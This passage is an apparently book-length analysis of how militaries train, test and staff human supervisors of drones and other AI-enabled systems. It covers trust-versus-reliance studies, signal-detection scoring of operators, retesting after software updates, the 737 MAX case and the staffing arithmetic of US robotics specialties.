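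This would happen by chance only about once in 33 hours. The crew should therefore look at the video after one miss and stop relying on the drone after two. Under this rule the sergeant would have acted at minute 20, three minutes before the man appeared. The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Thick fog could cause several in a row, but then the drone would be unreliable anyway.

In the last three minutes he adds the meaning of the green light to his card of limits, and the crew agrees to tick off each report of the guards. Ticking off reports is more useful than a reminder to be vigilant, because it gives the crew a small task every five minutes instead of a wait for a rare fault. In the next session with a fault, the drone should mislabel something instead, since practice with missed intruders may not teach him to doubt what the drone does report.

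### Operators who teach their own machine

Operators might understand a learning machine better if they had taught it themselves. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they would also trust it more. Forty infantry Marines played a computer game with a simulated version of a small ground robot. Nineteen believed that their play was training the robot's software. The other 21 used the game only to learn what the robot could do, and were told that a Silicon Valley firm had written its software. Each Marine then sent a real robot to scout a courtyard and a building while he counted blocks on another screen.

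A hidden researcher drove both robots, and for the first group he imitated the way each Marine had played. When Marines asked to steer the robot themselves, the researchers told them the remote control was not working.

| Measure | Marines who "trained" the robot | Marines with the "off-the-shelf" robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Trust score, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
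| Average glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Bad weather had ended the experiment early, and with so few Marines the first difference, though it looks large, could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 percentage points in favour of the off-the-shelf robot and 51 in favour of the trained one. The researchers would have needed about 90 Marines in each group to detect a 20-point difference reliably. The only clear result was that Marines who thought they were training the robot spent 28% longer on the same tasks in the game.

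The experiment tested how people are affected by believing they have taught a robot. It did not test what they learn by teaching one. It also treated fewer glances at the screen as a sign of greater trust, but for a supervisor, fewer glances are good only if the robot is reliable enough to need less watching. Because a person was secretly driving the robot, the experiment could not show which Marines would have caught a software fault.

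Yurkovich and colleagues still propose a full training cycle for an infantry battalion. A robot would arrive with basic skills, like a Marine fresh from infantry school. Its operator would train the software in a game, choose the best of several versions and load it into a robot from a shared pool. After each exercise, the operator would praise or criticise the robot's actions aloud. Before a mission, intelligence staff would turn drone pictures of the area into a new game for rehearsal. The software could adopt new behaviour only during a pause, after the operator had seen it in simulation and approved it.

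That approval rule is the best part of the proposal, because the operator would see a change before he had to rely on it. But thirty operators would produce thirty different robots. If one operator were wounded, his replacement would inherit a robot whose behavior he did not know, and a fault found in one robot might not exist in the next. This would undermine the common manual that Search calls for. A battalion could reduce the problem by letting operators adjust only a few preferences, such as speed and spacing, and keeping the rest of the software the same on every robot.

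Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, go further and propose "co-learning", in which the person and the AI continually learn from each other. Their mathematical model follows six quantities, including the person's expertise, his trust and the AI's authority. Authority changes at a rate of

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

They apply it to an invented cyberattack on the air defences of a coastal city. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the initial rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. The AI therefore gains authority from the start, although the person hardly trusts it and the two have little shared awareness of the situation. Trust later collapses in the simulation, and the AI's authority falls abruptly. The expected military advantage justifies the risk to civilians for only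 44% of the planning hour, so the planners would have to delay, change or abandon the attack.

Maathuis and Cools see this as evidence that the model is useful, but no people took part, and the results follow from the equations and numbers they chose. The model assumes that feedback from the AI increases a person's expertise and that mental workload reduces the gain. If that is right, operators should teach and learn in the debrief, not while alarms are sounding.

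They also cite a 2025 experiment in which van den Bosch and colleagues used structured co-learning with people and a robot in an urban search-and-rescue task. People came to understand their robot partner better, but the teams did not necessarily perform better. Similarly, a sergeant in the course for drone supervisors could learn to explain why the drone misses a crawling man and still fail to notice when it misses one.

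## Testing operators, and retesting them when the software changes

The base therefore has to test whether the sergeant notices the drone's mistakes, not only whether he can explain them. Asking operators in a survey how much they trust a machine is cheap and quick, but their answers are weak evidence of what they will do when the machine is wrong. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes surveys as a common way to measure trust in machines. Researchers also observe behaviour, such as whether people take a machine's advice, or record physical signs, such as brain activity and facial expressions.

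### What people say and what they do

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship past another with a computer aid that recommended which way to turn. The aid was wrong in 4 of the 32 cases that called for a turn. Afterwards the students rated how much they had trusted it. These ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with how often the students followed the aid, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20% (the correlation squared) of the differences in behaviour. A second experiment with 56 students found correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 in its two groups, or 35% and 45% of the differences.

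Those figures are fairly high for this kind of research. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 for people taking advice from an AI, which accounts for 18% of the variation. It may help to ask about a specific kind of trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds and found that only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, though weakly.

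People can also rely heavily on a machine they say they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's invented facts and shallow reasoning but used it a great deal. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an experiment in which an aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants used the aid more when it was more reliable, but the two groups' stated trust did not differ, so a supervisor who had only the questionnaires would have missed the change in use.

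The best evidence for questionnaires comes from a driving simulator. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, asked 40 drivers eight times per drive how much they trusted an automated car. On a sunny drive, they rated their trust at 5.7 out of 7 on average, took control 1.3 times, and spent 42% of the time looking at a video instead of the road. In heavy rain, with a car that swerved slightly, they rated their trust at 3.8, took control 3.3 times, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video.

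These results are consistent with the low correlations, because Ebinger and colleagues compared average behaviour in two situations. A crew's ratings may well drop after an alarming exercise, and the crew may also watch more closely, but a commander could not tell from this which of two sergeants will catch a fault. A personality test is unlikely to help either, since earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance.

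Even a questionnaire that predicted reliance perfectly would not measure readiness, because relying on a machine is good only when the machine is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises this objection to measures that simply count how often people agree with an AI. In the first ship experiment, students followed correct advice about turns 72% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. Students who followed the aid more often also scored higher because it was usually right, so an operator who never checks the advice may still get a good overall score.

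### Calibration and feedback

To find out whether trust is calibrated, a tester has to vary the conditions and compare the operator's reliance with the machine's reliability in each. The second ship experiment made such a comparison possible, because the aid made more errors in harder cases:

| Difficulty | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 81% |
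| Moderate | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 59% | 64% |

The students relied on the aid less as it became less reliable, which is the right direction. In moderate cases they even seem perfectly calibrated. But if a student followed the aid in a random 73% of those cases and turned the other way in the rest, he would be right in only

0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.61, or 61%

The operator would do better to follow the aid's advice every time and be right in 73% of cases. Matching averages are therefore only a rough check, and a tester also needs to know whether the advice the operator rejects is wrong. Across all difficulty levels, students followed wrong advice 57% of the time and correct advice 75% of the time, so they had some ability to distinguish the two. Showing half of them the aid's confidence in each recommendation made no significant difference.

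People misjudge how much to trust a machine if nobody tells them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People also tended to rely heavily on the AI at first, and to rely on it less only when they saw errors.

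The questions had nothing to do with weapons, but a sergeant on night patrol has the same problem. If the drone misses a man who then leaves quietly, nobody will tell the sergeant. A year of uneventful shifts therefore cannot replace a test with known answers, and the examiner should go through the answers with him afterwards.

### What to measure instead

A commander would learn much more from four measurements than from a trust score. The tester should count how many of the machine's errors the operator acts on and how many of its correct actions he stops. The tester should also record how long the operator takes to intervene and whether he succeeds after taking over.

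Timing should start when the evidence becomes available to the operator, which may be some minutes after the fault begins. If the base has 20 seconds to decide about a missile, the commander needs to know how often the operator takes longer than that, which an average doesn't show. An operator who usually takes 8 seconds but occasionally takes 40 may have a good average and still sometimes be too slow.

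Success after taking over needs its own test, since an operator may spot a fault promptly and then send the drone the wrong way. Suppose he notices 90% of errors, acts in time on 80% of those, and then brings the drone to safety in 85% of the cases that remain. He rescues

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.61, or 61%

of the failures. A unit that reported only the first figure would greatly overstate how much protection he provides.

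Armed forces have no settled standard for such tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

### Two operators with similar skill

Suppose two operators each supervise 200 simulator runs. The machine makes an error in 20 runs and acts correctly in the other 180.

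| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Errors missed | 8 | 2 |
| Correct actions overridden | 9 of 180 (5%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |

B looks more skilled if the tester counts only caught errors, while A looks more skilled if the tester counts only needless overrides. Signal-detection theory separates an operator's ability to tell errors from correct actions from his readiness to intervene. It assumes that each run arouses some amount of suspicion, which varies from run to run along a bell curve and is higher on average when the machine errs. The operator intervenes when his suspicion passes a threshold. His sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

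d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct actions overridden)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The results are

- A: 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.9
- B: 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.8

The two are about equally good at recognising errors, but A intervenes only when his suspicion is 1.64 standard deviations above its average for a correct action, while B intervenes at 0.52. If A acted as readily as B, he would catch about 18 errors too. He needs to know how serious a missed error is, so that he can decide how readily to intervene, and doesn't need another course on how the drone fails. An operator who caught 18 errors with only 9 needless overrides would be more skilled than either, with a d′ of 2.9.

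B misses six fewer errors than A but makes 45 more needless overrides, so the commander should prefer B only if a missed error does more than 45 ÷ 6 = 7.5 times as much harm as a needless override. If the two do equal harm, A leaves 17 bad outcomes, B leaves 56, and the machine with no supervisor leaves 20, so B would be worse than no supervisor. These comparisons assume that operators can correct every error they catch.

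The figure of 7.5 also depends on how often the machine errs. In the simulator it errs in one run in ten, but suppose that in service it errs in one action in 1,000. Over 1,000 actions, B would stop about 300 correct ones to catch 0.9 errors, while A would stop about 50 to catch 0.6. B would be the better choice only if a missed error were more than about 830 times as bad as a needless override. That is conceivable if the error is shooting a friendly guard and the override is a short delay, but unlikely if the drone only takes photographs. A tester who uses the simulator's threshold will therefore choose operators who intervene too often in service.

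### How many trials a claim needs

Twenty errors illustrate the difference but are too few to measure it well. At 95% confidence, A's 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 36% to 81%, and B's 18 out of 20 with a rate of about 68% to 99%.

A perfect score also needs many trials behind it. The formula used earlier for a recognition system's clean record also gives the highest plausible miss rate, *p*, of an operator who catches all of *n* independent errors:

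(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 60 errors, *p* is 0.049, so a perfect score supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the operator misses fewer than about 5% of errors. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of *p*.

| Errors presented, none missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An operator who misses one error must be tested on 93 errors to support the 5% claim, and one who misses two must be tested on 124. If only one run in ten contains an error and each run takes five minutes, testing an operator on 60 errors takes 600 runs, or 50 hours.

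A unit can save time by pooling its operators' results. If ten operators each face six errors and nobody misses any, the same arithmetic puts the group's average miss rate below 5%. But six catches show only that an individual operator's miss rate is probably below 39%, so the commander can't infer from the unit's good average that the sergeant on duty tonight is good.

The trials must also be independent. Showing the same crawling man 60 times mostly tests whether the operator remembers him. The errors should differ in kind, place and time of night, and the claim covers only the kinds of error the tester included.

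### Planting failures without announcing them

Testers, like instructors, have to plant errors, because a machine that makes one error in 1,000 actions would take about 60,000 actions to make 60 errors naturally. But operators who know they are being tested will be looking for errors.

Signal-detection arithmetic shows how much this could inflate a score. B caught 90% of the errors in the simulator, where one run in ten contained an error. If he returned to ordinary duty, came to expect no errors and intervened only as readily as A, his catch rate would drop to 56% with no loss of skill. In Ebinger and colleagues' driving experiment, drivers who experienced a failure watched the road more, but by the end of the same 15-minute drive they watched it no more than at the beginning. Testing an operator just after a dramatic failure would therefore also inflate the score.

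A unit therefore needs two kinds of test. One is a simulator session with many errors, which measures whether an operator can recognise them. The other is a few unannounced errors during ordinary shifts, which measure whether he still looks for them. Twenty operators who each face three unannounced errors over six months provide the 60 trials needed for a claim about the group, with little disruption to the working day.

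Planting errors during live duty is risky because an operator who suspects a test may ignore a real intruder. The instructor can reduce this risk by requiring the same first response to every alarm. Someone who knows about the planted error should also watch the real fence, and nobody should plant errors in a weapon that could fire because of them.

### What to do when the software changes

All these results describe an operator working with one version of the machine. After an update, an operator who has learned the old version's faults may intervene at the wrong times.

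The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) partly addresses this problem. It requires operational testing of AI-enabled systems to keep pace with changes to the AI and to continue while the system is in service. It also warns that training on the same data can produce a different model each time. Even an update meant to change nothing therefore needs checking. The 2024 edition does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, because testing procedures for them were not yet mature.

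Before an update reaches the sergeant's drone, a tester should run the old and new versions on the same fixed scenarios. These might be 500 recordings from the fence, 100 of each kind. The results here are invented:

| Recordings | Old version right | New version right | Right before, wrong now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing person, clear air | 96 | 99 | 0 |
| Crawling person, clear air | 84 | 93 | 2 |
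| Standing person, fog | 85 | 92 | 3 |
| Crawling person, fog | 70 | 52 | 22 |
| Deer | 90 | 97 | 1 |
| Total | 425 (85%) | 433 (87%) | 28 |

The new version is better on average, and a developer could truthfully advertise it as an improvement. But it now misses almost half of the people who crawl through fog, the conditions in which an intruder would crawl. The last column is the most useful to a crew because it lists cases in which their experience will mislead them.

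The unit should publish these differences in terms the crew can use. The sergeant will know to watch the video on foggy nights if he reads "reports about half of crawling people in fog, down from 70%", but not if he reads only "improved detection performance". He then updates the card of limits he made during training and adds the new version number. A short briefing should include a few of the 28 recordings, so that he sees the new errors before he has to catch one.

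Next he takes a test on what has changed, mainly how the drone behaves in fog. The tester should also include people crawling in clear air, because the drone has become better at finding them and an operator who is used to correcting it may now waste time double-checking it. Functions that behave the same in both versions need only a few spot checks.

The base should also keep the old version ready to reinstall, along with its card of limits. It should decide beforehand what would justify going back, because a commander who has just announced the upgrade may otherwise keep finding reasons to wait another week. Going back may reopen a security hole that the update closed, and crews who have adapted to the new version will need another briefing. Running one version over the northern fence and the other over the southern would be worse, because the sergeant would have to remember which drone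 has which faults.

Sometimes there is no time for all this. If an enemy discovers how to hide from the drone, the base may need a software correction overnight. The commander can then install it with a temporary restriction, such as requiring a person to watch all video from the drone until the comparison is complete.

Fixed scenarios cover only what somebody thought to record. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. The 2024 manual therefore calls for a set of independent test data that grows over time and includes situations unlike those in training. Testers must not share this set with the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass. It makes sense to keep test scenarios from operators too, because a scenario no longer tests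 crews who have already discussed it.

### What aviation can teach, and where it stops

Airlines already retrain people for new versions of a machine. A pilot who moves between versions of the same aircraft type takes "differences training", which covers only what has changed. A minor change may need only reading, while one that affects handling may need a simulator. This is a good model because the amount of training depends on the change, and people don't have to repeat all their training each time.

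The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when operators are not trained on new software. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) explains that Boeing moved the engines on the wing to save fuel, which changed how the aircraft flew. To avoid the extensive training that a new type of aircraft would require, Boeing added software called MCAS, which made the MAX handle like an older 737 and could push the nose down automatically. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 paper by Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers, which adds that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that Boeing deliberately left MCAS out of the flight manuals. When the sensor gave false readings on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, the pilots faced repeated dives and contradictory warnings for which nobody had trained them.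 Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Christianson and colleagues stress misplaced trust in the software at several levels, while Beers stresses what Boeing concealed from pilots. Beers's point matters more for training, because differences training depends on an honest list of differences and Boeing had a financial reason to keep that list short. Testers should therefore base the list on how the machine behaves as well as on the changes its maker reports.

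MCAS was also an easier case than a learning machine, because it followed fixed rules and its engineers knew they had added it. Retraining recognition software to find deer more accurately can make it worse at finding crawling people in fog. That change comes from the data, not from a line of code that somebody wrote, so even an honest developer may not know about it until somebody tests for it. The developer can't safely assume that an update to one function didn't change the others.

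Frequent updates also increase the time operators spend on retests. If a retest takes two days, an operator spends an average of one day a year on retests when the software changes every two years, and 24 days a year when it changes monthly. With monthly updates, an armed force would have to release fewer of them, or automate the comparison so that most updates need only a short briefing. A machine that keeps learning while in service has no stable version to test. It would have to stop learning between tests, or learn only within limits that the tests had covered.

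Christianson and colleagues suggest evaluating operators of AI systems continuously, as air forces do with aircrew, and introducing new systems in phases. Both proposals suit machines that learn better than a single licence does. Continuous evaluation lets a unit notice when an operator's results get worse after an update, even if the comparison missed the cause.

### Who sets the pass mark

The commander should decide how serious a missed error is compared with a needless override, because he answers for both. Testers who do not depend on him for promotion should run the test and set its pass mark according to his decision. The developer should not do either job, because a hard test makes its product look difficult to use. The school that trained the operators should not do them either if its superiors judge it by how many pass.

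The commander will be tempted to lower the pass mark when he is short of people, because a test that leaves gaps in the duty roster is unpopular in any unit. He will notice an unfilled shift immediately, but the harm from a weak operator may not appear for years.

Unlimited retakes can easily weaken a test as much as openly lowering the pass mark. Suppose an operator must catch 18 of 20 errors to pass. One who catches 80% of errors on average has a 21% chance of passing by luck. If he may try three times with fresh scenarios, his chance rises to 50%. Lowering the mark to 16 would raise his chance on a single attempt to 63%.

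Retakes are still fair, because an operator who really catches 95% of errors has about an 8% chance of failing the first attempt. The tester should combine the results of all attempts instead of counting only the best one. An operator who catches 17, 16 and 18 errors in three tests of 20 errors each has caught 51 of 60, or 85%, which is below a 90% standard.

In an emergency, a commander may have to use an operator who failed the test. The commander should then sign a waiver in his own name, with an end date, and reduce the operator's workload, for example by assigning him one drone instead of four or putting a qualified colleague beside him. The recorded score should remain a fail, because the next commander may use it to decide how many drones the operator can supervise.

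## Building a corps of robotics specialists

Testing one sergeant takes several other people, who plant the errors, compare the software versions, repair the drones and tell the commander that the new software misses almost half of the people who crawl through fog. A single air base might manage this with a few volunteers, but an armed force with thousands of machines has to create jobs for this work and keep people in them long enough to become good at it.

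### Five jobs

| Job | Work at the air base | What the person must know best |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Supervises the drones during a shift and takes over when they err | What each drone is doing now |
| Maintainer | Repairs drones, installs updates and can reinstall the old version | Which parts and software each drone has |
| Tester | Compares versions, plants errors and scores operators | Where drones and operators fail |
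| Trainer | Teaches the course and leads the debriefs | Which mistakes trainees make, and why |
| Adviser | Tells the commander what the drones can and cannot do | How far the commander's plan depends on them |

*The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the training chief of the US Army's Special Forces sees a need for more than drone pilots and mechanics. Of the five jobs, the adviser's is probably the least familiar. Suppose the commander wants to take the guards off the northern fence at two in the morning because the drones will cover it. The adviser has read the tester's figures and knows that fog is forecast from three o'clock, so he tells the commander to keep the guards. He does not have to fly well, but he needs to understand the plan and have enough standing to persuade the commander to change it.

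One person can do two of these jobs, as long as testers stay independent of the school. An operator who also repairs drones will learn that a smeared lens causes missed reports.

### A separate branch, specialists in units, or training for everyone

Ukraine created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024, and Russia formed one of its own in 2025. In such a branch, people who understand the work run the school, set the standards and decide promotions. The US Army's experience with space operations shows what can happen when soldiers have no permanent specialty. The Vanguard USA's *Army moves 600 soldiers into new enlisted space specialty* explains that the Army used to borrow enlisted soldiers from other branches for space posts, and often lost their training and experience when they went back. *US Army transfers 600 enlisted soldiers to Space Operations Branch* (Sampson, 2026)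 reports that in October 2026 the Army moved 600 soldiers into a permanent specialty, the first lasting enlisted group in its space branch. This history is good evidence against borrowing soldiers, but the new specialty is too recent to show that it works better.

A separate branch can easily end up too far from the units that need it. A specialist who joins an infantry battalion the day before an attack does not know its officers or habits, and the officers may treat the machines as somebody else's responsibility. Ukraine has drone units in its ordinary brigades as well as in its new branch.

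Placing specialists permanently in ordinary units avoids this and suits an army that expects to have robots everywhere. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises an argument by two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, that autonomy matters once a brigade has enough machines to change how it fights as a whole. A visiting team could hardly look after that many machines.

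But a lone specialist can easily be absent or misused. If he is away one day in five for leave, courses or illness, his unit has no specialist 20% of the time. With two specialists whose absences are independent, the unit has none only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but a corps of 600 can then serve only 300 units. His superiors may also not understand his job well enough to judge his work, and may give him other tasks whenever the drones are not in use.

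The cheapest arrangement is to teach everyone a little. All new US Army recruits now get a basic introduction to drones. The U.S. Department of War's *Naval Academy Integrates Robotics, Autonomous Systems Into Summer Training* reports that future naval officers launched air, surface and underwater robots from training vessels, and that the academy will receive 80 small attack drones to give them "baseline familiarity". Such training helps future commanders ask sensible questions, but it is a poor way to produce supervisors because the knowledge is shallow and soon out of date. It may also make people overconfident, as Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey suggested.

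It seems best to combine basic lessons for everyone, pairs of specialists in the units that use the machines most, and a small central office that runs the specialists' school, tests and promotions. This judgement is based on how each arrangement fails, not on a trial.

### What exists in late 2026

The American services have moved towards specialists in ordinary units, with several new occupations in under three years:

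| Occupation | Who can join | Training | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy Robotics Warfare Specialist | Sailors who have worked with unmanned vehicles, and recruits | Electronics school, then a course on a particular machine | Left open in 2024 |
| Army 15X, drone specialist | Recruits, and soldiers from older drone jobs | 15 weeks | Over 250 graduates by August 2026, with 2,000 to 3,000 planned |
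| Army 390A, robotics technician | Soldiers in special operations units who hold a Secret clearance | 19 weeks | First 10 in October 2026 |
| Army 49B, AI officer | Officers eligible for voluntary transfer | Graduate-level study and practical work | First selection from January 2026 |
| Navy unmanned surface warfare officer | Junior officers | 12-month tour with unmanned vessels | First 2 in March 2026 |

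The Navy order *Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (U.S. Navy, 2024) describes the occupation as "small and highly selective". The Navy expects these sailors to be the experts on computer vision, autonomy and machine learning aboard its robots. Applicants need a total of 222 on one of several sets of four aptitude tests, according to *Establishment of Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating Fact Sheet* (U.S. Navy, 2024). That is an average of 55.5 per test, only modestly above the 50 that a typical young American scores, so most of the selection must come from the experience the Navy asks for. The first recruit to contract directly for the job did so on 27 August 2024 (U.S. Navy, 2024). According to the fact sheet, the Navy expected to have a dedicated school by fiscal 2026 and to send recruits through the electronics technicians' school until then.

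The Army's 15X course trains generalists. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Drone Team inspires future innovators at SkillsUSA 2026* explains that the new specialty combines operating, maintenance and planning, which earlier specialties separated. In *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026), Colonel Michael Gourgues, who commands the training, compares his soldiers' task to mastering 30 different weapons instead of one rifle. His instructors therefore aim for a "jack of all trades" who can learn a new drone in hours, and they change the course for every class. Some graduates will advise commanders, which is a lot to expect after 15 weeks, particularly since about two-thirds of the first wave are new recruits who have never seen how a commander makes a plan.

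The 390A job comes closer to the adviser's role. Its holders are warrant officers, technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. They will serve in brigades and groups, where they will advise commanders as well as program, build and repair machines, according to Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026). Jerry Brown, a senior warrant officer, said this work "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for a member of a Special Forces team. Slayton's *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (2026) reports that the course ends with students designing, printing and coding a new robot in field conditions. Special operations forces also train soldiers who will stay in their own units and lead the use of robots there. Wasickanin's *Forging Overmatch* (2026) describes the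 first class of one such course.

The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) describes the 49B field, whose officers will build, deploy and maintain AI systems. The Army says candidates with advanced technical education will be particularly competitive.

The US Air Force has created a unit rather than an occupation. Its Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada works out how to use collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that Search helped test. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes an exercise in which the unit practised refuelling the aircraft, loading them with dummy missiles and launching them again. Dutch personnel attended because the two countries are working on shared software standards.

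### Staffing 600 posts

Creating an occupation is easier than keeping it full. Take a corps with 600 posts in which people stay four years, a quarter of trainees fail, and classes of 20 last half a year:

- people to replace each year: 600 ÷ 4 = 150
- trainees who must enter: 150 ÷ 0.75 = 200
- classes each year: 200 ÷ 20 = 10
- classes running at once: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- instructors, at one per five students: 5 × 20 ÷ 5 = 20

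The 20 instructors come from the corps of 600, which leaves 580 people for other work. To keep 600 people outside the school, the corps needs about 621, because the additional people must also be replaced and their replacements need instructors.

The length of stay matters more than anything the school is likely to change:

| Years in post | To replace each year | Must enter training | Classes running at once | Instructors | Share in their first year |
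|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| 4 | 150 | 200 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 6 | 100 | 133 | 3.3 | 13 | 17% |

A force that reassigns its robotics specialists after two years instead of four needs twice as many instructors, and half of its corps will be beginners. It also has fewer experienced people to choose as instructors.

Retesting can take even more time than teaching. Two-day retests after monthly updates would take 24 of each person's roughly 230 working days a year. Across 600 posts, the corps would lose the equivalent of about 63 people, three times as many as the school takes.

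The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the Army's plans. Gourgues expected to have trained 770 drone specialists by the end of 2026. If the Army trained that many every year and each stayed four years, it could sustain about 3,080 posts, slightly above the top of its planned range. But a third of the first wave are soldiers transferring from older drone jobs, and that supply will run out. Without transfers, the Army would train about 513 recruits a year, enough to sustain about 2,050 posts. Gourgues says the number of beds in the barracks currently limits how many specialists he can train.

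The robotics technicians are much scarcer. Slayton reports that on 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary ordered posts for them and for drone specialists in "all applicable Army units". The Army had ten technicians at the time. A school running one 19-week class of ten after another would produce about 27 a year, enough to sustain about 82 posts if tours lasted three years and nobody failed. The Army will need larger classes, longer tours or a narrow reading of "applicable".

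### Keeping experience in the corps

Bonuses could keep people longer, but the Navy's robotics specialists receive neither a reenlistment bonus nor special pay, according to its 2024 fact sheet. The Army relies partly on required service. Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Opens Recruiting for Robotics Warrant Officer MOS* says applicants must be able to serve three years after the course, and Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025) gives the same period for AI officers. This requirement delays departures, but the Army still loses the experience of anyone who leaves when the period ends.

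Soldiers may be more interested in technical work than planners fear, since nearly 3,000 applied for the Army's 600 space posts. But a large number of applicants does not mean that people will stay, and civilian employers may pay more for someone who can test autonomous software than for someone who can jam a satellite signal.

Promotion often removes experts from the work they do well. According to Soldier Systems Daily, the Army made the robotics technician a warrant officer partly because it feared losing the expertise of soldiers who had chosen unconventional paths, such as working with robots. Warrant officers can rise in rank while remaining technical experts. The Navy has done less to address the problem. The U.S. Navy's *NEOCS Package for the Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* states that repeated tours in the same unit should not harm the career of a sailor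 who performs well. Yet its guidance on promotion to chief petty officer mainly rewards leadership, such as a year in charge of a section, so an excellent tester who leads nobody would probably wait longer than the average of 14 years.

Rotation doesn't have to waste a specialist's experience if the next post uses it. The Navy plans 48 months at sea for a new specialist, then 36 ashore, then 54 at sea. He can teach at the robotics school while ashore, and in later shore tours he can work in a test squadron or manage a programme. His experience as an operator makes him better at these training and testing jobs. But the same career path also lists recruiting, the honour guard and duty in a military prison. If his robot's software changes monthly, a specialist who spends 36 months in one of those posts will have missed 36 updates by the time he returns to sea.

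DVIDS's *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet* explains that the Navy's unmanned surface warfare officers will alternate between conventional warships and unmanned vessels. One of the first two, Ensign Patrick Close, sees himself as a liaison between the two fleets. How much a person rotates should depend on the job. Rotation is good preparation for an adviser, who must understand the commander's problems, but it would be bad for a tester, whose knowledge goes out of date faster.

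Merging occupations can reduce expertise even if nobody leaves. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) reports that the Army planned to combine the soldiers who run Patriot's fire control with those who run its launchers from October 2026. A larger pool makes vacancies easier to fill, but unless the Army also lengthens the training, each soldier has less time to learn either job. Hawley had already complained that Patriot crews moved on before they were proficient. Trident Newspaper's *Future naval occupations determined to ensure readiness* describes the opposite approach in Canada's navy, which plans to turn nine occupations into thirteen because combat systems have become more complex, though not because of robots in particular. Canadian sailors mostly ask about pay and whether they can keep their specialised skills.

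### A say in software and purchases

Specialists are also more likely to stay, and are certainly more useful, if someone fixes the faults they report. Ding's account of Aegis and Patriot showed that operators' comments usually arrive late. The Air Force now wants them earlier. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* says the Experimental Operations Unit includes operators in development from the start, and Defense Daily's *Experimental Operations Unit Flights To Spur CCA Increment 2 Requirements* reports that the unit's flights are meant to shape the requirements for the next batch of aircraft. Official testers watched the exercise and collected their own data, an arrangement worth keeping because operators who helped design an aircraft may be reluctant to fail it.

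Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then the U.S. Navy's most senior officer, wanted a robotics team that could "provide input in machine-learning feedback processes". In practice, a specialist might tell developers which of a drone's errors crews fail to catch. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) shows why this matters with the example of software that looks for roadside bombs. The easiest software to build finds the badly hidden bombs, which soldiers can see anyway.

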